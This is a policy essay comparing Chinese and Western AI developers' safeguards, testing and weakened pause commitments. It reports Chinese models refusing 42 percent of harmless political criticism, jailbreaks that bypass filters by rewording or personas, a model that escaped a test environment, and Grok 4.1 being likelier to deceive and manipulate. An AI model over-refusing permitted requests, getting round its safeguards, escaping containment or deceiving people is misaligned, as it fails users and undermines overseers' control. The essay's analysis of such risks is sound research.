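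The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without calling for action. Liu and colleagues then asked the same models to label the requests. Excluding Doubao, which refused some of the labelling, the models correctly identified 95 percent of this criticism as containing no call to action. The models can therefore distinguish criticism from organising, but their developers have let them refuse such criticism anyway. The researchers suggest that developers may do this because a forbidden answer could harm them far more than an unnecessary refusal. If so, the companies accept a less useful product to avoid trouble with the regulator, even though customers can easily leave.

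Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. The American models they tested also refused more when a request concerned China, though no Chinese law binds their developers. Training data could account for part of the effect in both groups. The gap was also much smaller when the researchers wrote to the Chinese models in Chinese. Evasive answers made up 23 percent of those models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting evasions as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but not to its size in English.

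Some of the recorded refusals were errors that a content check on the hosted service returned instead of an answer. Alibaba runs such a check on Qwen, so API customers get at least some political filtering, and the company pays for it despite its price cuts.

### A filter that leaks

The required political filtering is also easy to bypass. Liu and colleagues took political requests that the Chinese models had refused in English and used a program to reword each one up to 64 times. The program got an answer in 74.5 percent of cases, a result they call preliminary. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with persona jailbreaks, which V4-Pro resisted less than half the time. The two studies' results differ for Gemini, which was robust in the first and weak in the second, so the figures depend heavily on the kind of jailbreak.

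Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep forbidden political content out of their models' answers, yet a patient user can still get it. This finding is the hardest one for the incentive explanation to account for. Perhaps the developers don't know how to make their models refuse reliably, which would also explain why the models end up helping with weapons requests.

The official test counts refusals on questions drawn from a prepared set, so a developer that passes has little to gain from defending against 64 rewordings. Political censorship also doesn't need to stop everyone. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that censorship works by adding effort, because most people give up. A safeguard against biological weapons must be more reliable, since one determined user may be enough to cause a disaster. Companies could therefore become very good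 at political filtering and learn little that helps them build safeguards against biological weapons.

Doubao resisted all 100 persona jailbreaks, as did GPT-5.4. This is evidence against a general lack of skill among Chinese developers. The test covered only one type of jailbreak, but at least one Chinese company has evidently learned to defend against it.

### Who in China can test for dangerous capabilities

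Several Chinese institutes do the kind of work that the developers rarely publish. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing the largest risks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The laboratory then applied it to a range of leading models. Its technical report covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models, a broader range than the cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests that outsiders have looked for from the developers. Concordia's work on the framework shows that it understands the subject, but not that it could run the tests alone.

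In Beijing, a team under Yi Zeng built a benchmark with 94 categories of risk, from insults to the loss of human control. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 22 models, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, and adds five kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT families beside them or close behind. Other testers have judged DeepSeek much more harshly. The ranking combines 20 areas, many of them about ordinary harmful content, so a model can do well overall and still do badly on a few dangerous subjects.

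Much of this benchmark measures how often a model does something it shouldn't, which is usually easier than measuring how much real help it could give an attacker. Tong and colleagues have shown that Beijing researchers can build broad tests, but their results can't replace a developer's own assessment.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has tested models since April 2024, and its first questions already covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity. ChinAI reports that the academy's July 2025 ratings, which covered coding, put two models at high risk. The academy also found that one Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to elicit it. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round, with certificates for those assessed. Most of its published results are anonymous, so they do little to help the reputations of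 careful developers or hurt those of careless ones.

By mid-2025, the Chinese SuperCLUE group had not updated its safety benchmark for about a year and a half, though it posted other rankings at least weekly. The Shanghai laboratory and Fudan University had not updated theirs since December 2023. All of these groups presumably still had the expertise to run the tests.

The developers have published far less than these institutes. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a leading text model in all three areas. Accounts of K3.1 Pro's launch mention tests for hacking but not for biological weapons or loss of control.

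Zhang Linghan, a law professor, said in an interview relayed by ChinAI that China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular simulated attacks. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

### The best case for missing know-how

A defender of the know-how explanation can accept everything so far and answer that the two safeguards were never equally difficult.

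Chinese internet companies have had to police political content for many years. Their chatbot filters could build on existing lists of forbidden words, staff who review posts, and experience judging what officials would object to. Forbidden topics also tend to show in the wording of a request, and wrongly refusing a harmless request does little damage because it only annoys one user.

Specialists designing a test for biological risk have almost nothing to build on, and a mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe. They first have to decide which step holds an attacker back. For example, a model that can explain why a particular experiment keeps failing may be more dangerous than one that only recites a virology textbook. They then need tasks that measure such help without producing instructions an attacker could use. Next, they must give the model tools, repeated attempts and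 sometimes extra training, because otherwise the test may understate what it can do. Finally, they have to compare the result with what a person could manage using a search engine.

Much of that skill is tacit, and people learn it by working beside others who have it. Those people have good reason not to publish everything, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge can itself teach something about weapons. American developers can turn to non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and to government testers at CAISI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China announced a counterpart to such government institutes in February 2025, the China AI Safety & Development Association. Its members include the former vice minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whom the Carnegie Endowment describes as influential experts with strong government and international connections.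 But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that later in 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

Officials would struggle to help. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people with the specialised ability to evaluate the most advanced models are outside the bodies that have authority.

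Tong and colleagues' results also support this case. Nearly all the models they tested did well on familiar harmful content and worse on agents, science and loss of control. Tong and colleagues think developers have had years to train against the older risks, and that models have often learned to avoid suspicious words without recognizing what a request is for. They also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than ordinary V3.2 by several measures. If better reasoning weakens refusals and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this, lack of knowledge is an obstacle to safety.

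A lack of know-how may explain why most Chinese releases come with no biology results, but it explains the lack of hacking results less well. A hacking test is largely easy to score, because the attack either takes over the target or it doesn't, and every AI company employs programmers who could run one. Zhipu and Moonshot both tested for hacking before they reported anything about weapons biology, as one would expect if know-how were the obstacle. But most Chinese releases come with no hacking results either, which a lack of biologists can't explain.

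The Shanghai laboratory is a bigger problem for the argument that developers stay silent about dangerous capabilities because they lack the skill to test for them. A developer without that skill could ask the laboratory to test a model before release and publish the result, though this would take some time and mean giving up some control over the message. It could also publish a crude test of its own and admit the test's limits.

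The history of political filtering also suggests that companies can develop expertise once they are required to. Old word lists were only a start, because a chatbot composes new sentences and users can ask for the same thing in endless ways. Developers still had to write thousands of test questions and train models to refuse some while answering similar but harmless ones, and they did so once they couldn't launch otherwise. Biosecurity specialists would take longer to train than content reviewers, but companies are unlikely to develop that expertise unless they have to.

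### Eric Xu's argument

Eric Xu of Huawei has offered a different reason for the missing tests. At the company's annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026, he said that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may therefore see a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, but added that development and risk management need to be balanced (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*).

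Xu has an interest in the matter, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment used to train advanced models. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab shares his premise, though not necessarily his conclusion. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, quotes Qian, who thinks people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. According to The Korea Times, she has also argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress towards self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

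The premise was reasonable in 2024, when Chinese models were weaker. By September 2026 it was out of date for several companies. Moonshot's K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, and Zhipu had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at hacking. Chinese officials also seemed to see the danger as current. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against advanced models that escape from test environments and attack real systems.

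Xu's reasoning is also somewhat circular, because a company learns whether its model can help with an attack by testing it. If Chinese developers perceive fewer dangers than American ones, that may be because their models are weaker or because they test less often. Building stronger models before testing for dangers is a riskier way to find out which explanation is right than testing the current ones.

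Still, if developers sincerely believe what Xu said, that belief explains their conduct better than low prices do. Having more money does not give a company more reason to test a model it thinks is harmless. Foreign help with testing methods would not change much either until that belief changed.

### What the pledges and the new framework leave open

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to a newsletter summary that Longterm Wiki reproduces. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more open about what the models can do. Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises, and the commitments don't require them to run any particular biological or hacking test, publish the results by a certain date or hold back a model that does badly. The following month, DeepSeek released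 R1, which had weak resistance to jailbreaks.

A promise of this kind could still matter if customers or journalists held companies to it. So far they seem to have had little basis for doing so, because "testing with simulated attacks" can mean anything from an afternoon spent entering a list of rude questions to a month of work by specialists.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released on 14 September 2026, is much more detailed. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The companies that took part can hardly claim to be unaware of the risks.

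TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control where this leads. It then classifies risks, proposes technical remedies and gives separate guidance to AI developers, deployers, operators and users. One appendix explains how to grade risks, and another covers managing agents in about 14 pages. Yet the opening principles put promoting innovation first, with preventing risks as the starting point and the goal.

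The framework is advisory, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for a biology test. A foreign ministry spokesman described it as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had said that the second edition was not a binding regulatory document, though it might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. A company can ignore the third edition's guidance on model development and still register its chatbot, provided the chatbot refuses the questions it is required to refuse.

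Binding law has moved more slowly. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements for it, according to AI Safety in China. The draft controls on hacking tools apply to exports. Beijing hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has urged. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

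The second safeguard is becoming compulsory only for agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, stop and recover from an agent's improper actions. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

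The standard would offer a fairer comparison than political filtering does, because controlling agents is difficult and Chinese developers have little experience to draw on. If companies soon publish competent tests of their agents without raising prices, then they mainly lacked a reason to do so before. If they try hard and their agents still escape, the know-how explanation will look much stronger. Officials may instead write the standard so that a company can pass it with a prepared list of questions, and developers would then take that route.

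## Developers outside China

The American company xAI and the French company Mistral both received an F in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, as DeepSeek did. However, neither xAI nor Mistral answers to Chinese regulators or sells mainly in China.

The companies received the same grade but differ greatly in what they publish. The Future of Life Institute recorded which dangerous-capability tests each company had published for its main model.

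| Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Deception or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
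| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

(Zhipu did publish a hacking score for GLM-5, but as a measure of ability, not of risk.)

Mistral published as little as the Chinese companies, while xAI published a good deal more.

### xAI after Grok 4

xAI's disclosure is fairly recent. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which leading developers describe a model's safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk, the company's founder, had called AI more "dangerous than nukes". Some Chinese developers may skip tests because they think their models are harmless, but Musk could hardly claim that.

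The programmer Willison (2025) also noticed the missing safety report. Grok had just produced racist and Nazi material, which a statement on its account blamed on the chatbot's instructions. Willison quoted the developer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change in instructions doesn't have this effect on other companies' models. If Bicking was right, the model's safeguards were weak, and a safety report might have revealed this.

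In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework, and in November it published tests of Grok 4.1. By xAI's own measures, the new model was more likely to deceive and manipulate, but xAI released it anyway. The framework permits this because it states that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, though it doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

The tests were modest. xAI's biology and chemistry tests relied heavily on question sets it could run automatically. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 12 people with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures that go wrong. A company with little money could copy xAI's approach, so cost is a poor explanation for why Mistral and DeepSeek published nothing.

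xAI's grade fell from D to F even as it disclosed more. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that it had ranked fourth in the previous edition. By summer it was seventh. The panel's criticisms included reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey. Zhipu, with its thin margins and heavy losses, told the institute that its Safety Center had at least ten technical staff. Nobody has verified that number, but it suggests that a company in the price war can maintain a team that xAI, outside it, couldn't be shown to have.

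Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that companies have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does", which he blamed on the lack of regulation. Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so his view is unsurprising, but it explains the Grok 4 launch without reference to prices.

### Mistral's defence

Mistral has no published safety framework, although it promised to write one when it signed the same Seoul commitments as Zhipu. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish open weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Businesses that use its models decide how to train them further and can add whatever controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

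This is a reasonable defence of light refusal training, since a hospital and a games studio need different limits, but a much weaker one of publishing no tests. A hospital that downloads Mistral Large 3 can add a filter, but it lacks the means to test whether the model would help somebody make a pathogen. Open weights alone don't explain the low grade. Zhipu and Alibaba also publish their weights, and both earned a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

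Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Less worried reviewers might have given Mistral a better grade, but the same columns in the table would still have been empty.

The panel thought Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. If they are sincere, their view resembles Eric Xu's, and higher prices wouldn't change it.

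Mistral's result is also evidence against the view that the law determines safeguards. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places, yet its leading developer came last. The panel thought European rules on general-purpose models would make a difference only if officials enforce them rigorously. A rule that nobody has yet enforced gives a company much less reason to act than China's rules on political content do.

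### The weakened promises to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than Chinese developers, and Google and Meta have large profits from advertising. All four published frameworks for what they would do if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions and found that each company had weakened its promise to stop.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later policy |
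|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind its models | February 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: release riskier models with required safeguards, which it may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
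| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold | "May" do so in the second version, and no commitment in the third |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level, and don't release at the "high" level | April 2026: develop and release "with mitigations" |

OpenAI still says in its new policy that it will halt development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can relax its requirements to match a rival only if it says so publicly, the overall risk doesn't rise, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

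Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its earlier promise was the clearest. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required to keep risk acceptable. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the protections ready, the company had to stop. The new policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, removed that rule.

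Anthropic gave competition as a reason. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company referred to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy, Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that stops alone may leave development to less careful ones.

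But every developer can use this argument, and if each waits for the others to stop first, none will stop. The panel said that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom". Anthropic's remaining promise also applies only while the company judges itself to be well ahead. This closely resembles the mathematical race in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

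A company that no longer wants to keep a promise has an obvious reason to blame its rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought competitive pressure was an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one, and reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word. Even if the explanation is entirely honest, it concerns capability rather than price, because a rival that is "blazing ahead" is building better models.

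In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outsiders check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. Its board and an oversight trust must also approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals plays a major part. These measures make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, but none would oblige it to stop. The panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'.

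### Restraint that costs money

A company that drops a promise to pause can still limit the release of a model that worries it. Anthropic judged Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June 2026, it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

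Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department imposed a further cost on Anthropic by ordering it to suspend the model on national security grounds. A company with other products and a large income can survive the loss of its newest model for a time. Zhipu, with only about a year's cash, would have found such a loss much harder to survive. When it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, it could still sell access to the model. High revenue therefore seems to make expensive caution easier, though it doesn't guarantee it.

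The richest companies' caution also had limits. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause. But the proposals required several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause.

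The three leading developers could also have paid for more testing than they did. No company ran a trial to measure how much its main model would help people carry out dangerous work, and the panel considered this a serious gap. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

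### The American price cuts of August 2026

By the summer, American developers were facing some of the same price pressure as Chinese ones. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

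After an 80 percent cut, OpenAI would need to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. If thin margins weaken safeguards, a cut like this should eventually weaken them. So far there is no sign that either company dropped a test, dismissed safety staff or brought a launch forward because of its prices. An effect would take time to appear, since developers had presumably tested these models before cutting their prices. The institute had also finished gathering evidence in June, so its next edition will be the first that could show an effect.

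The cuts can't explain the weakened promises, because all four companies had changed their policies by April 2026.

Customers were also still paying more for American models, an advantage that most Chinese developers lack. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in the month to August were Chinese. Yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task, according to Liu. This is the kind of premium that Klein and Leffler described. It may help explain why American developers test more, but it didn't keep them from weakening their promises.

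### Differences that limit the comparison

Some models from outside China also have thin safeguards, and wealthy developers don't always choose strong ones even when they can afford them. But this doesn't prove that low prices do no harm. Mistral is also partly exposed to the price war, because its open-weight models have to compete with cheap Chinese ones for customers around the world.

The law also differs. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. xAI published its tests of Grok 4.1 in the autumn that California passed its law, so it may have been preparing to comply. China had no equivalent rule that would have pushed DeepSeek to publish its own tests.

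American companies also get more publicity than Chinese ones when they skip a safety step. Fortune reported Grok 4's missing system card within about a week of the launch, while few journalists outside China would notice the same omission from MiniMax. Investors can rush any company, whatever its prices, and the index doesn't measure that pressure.

Distance from the frontier is the hardest factor to separate from money, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both the most money to spend on tests and the most dangerous models to test. Either could explain their better record. Meta's case helps a little to separate the two. Meta was rich long before it had a leading model, but it ranked only sixth in the previous index. It rose to fourth with Muse Spark, a model that it judged to pose a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards were added. Since Meta already had the money,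 this suggests that its testing improved as its models became more dangerous.
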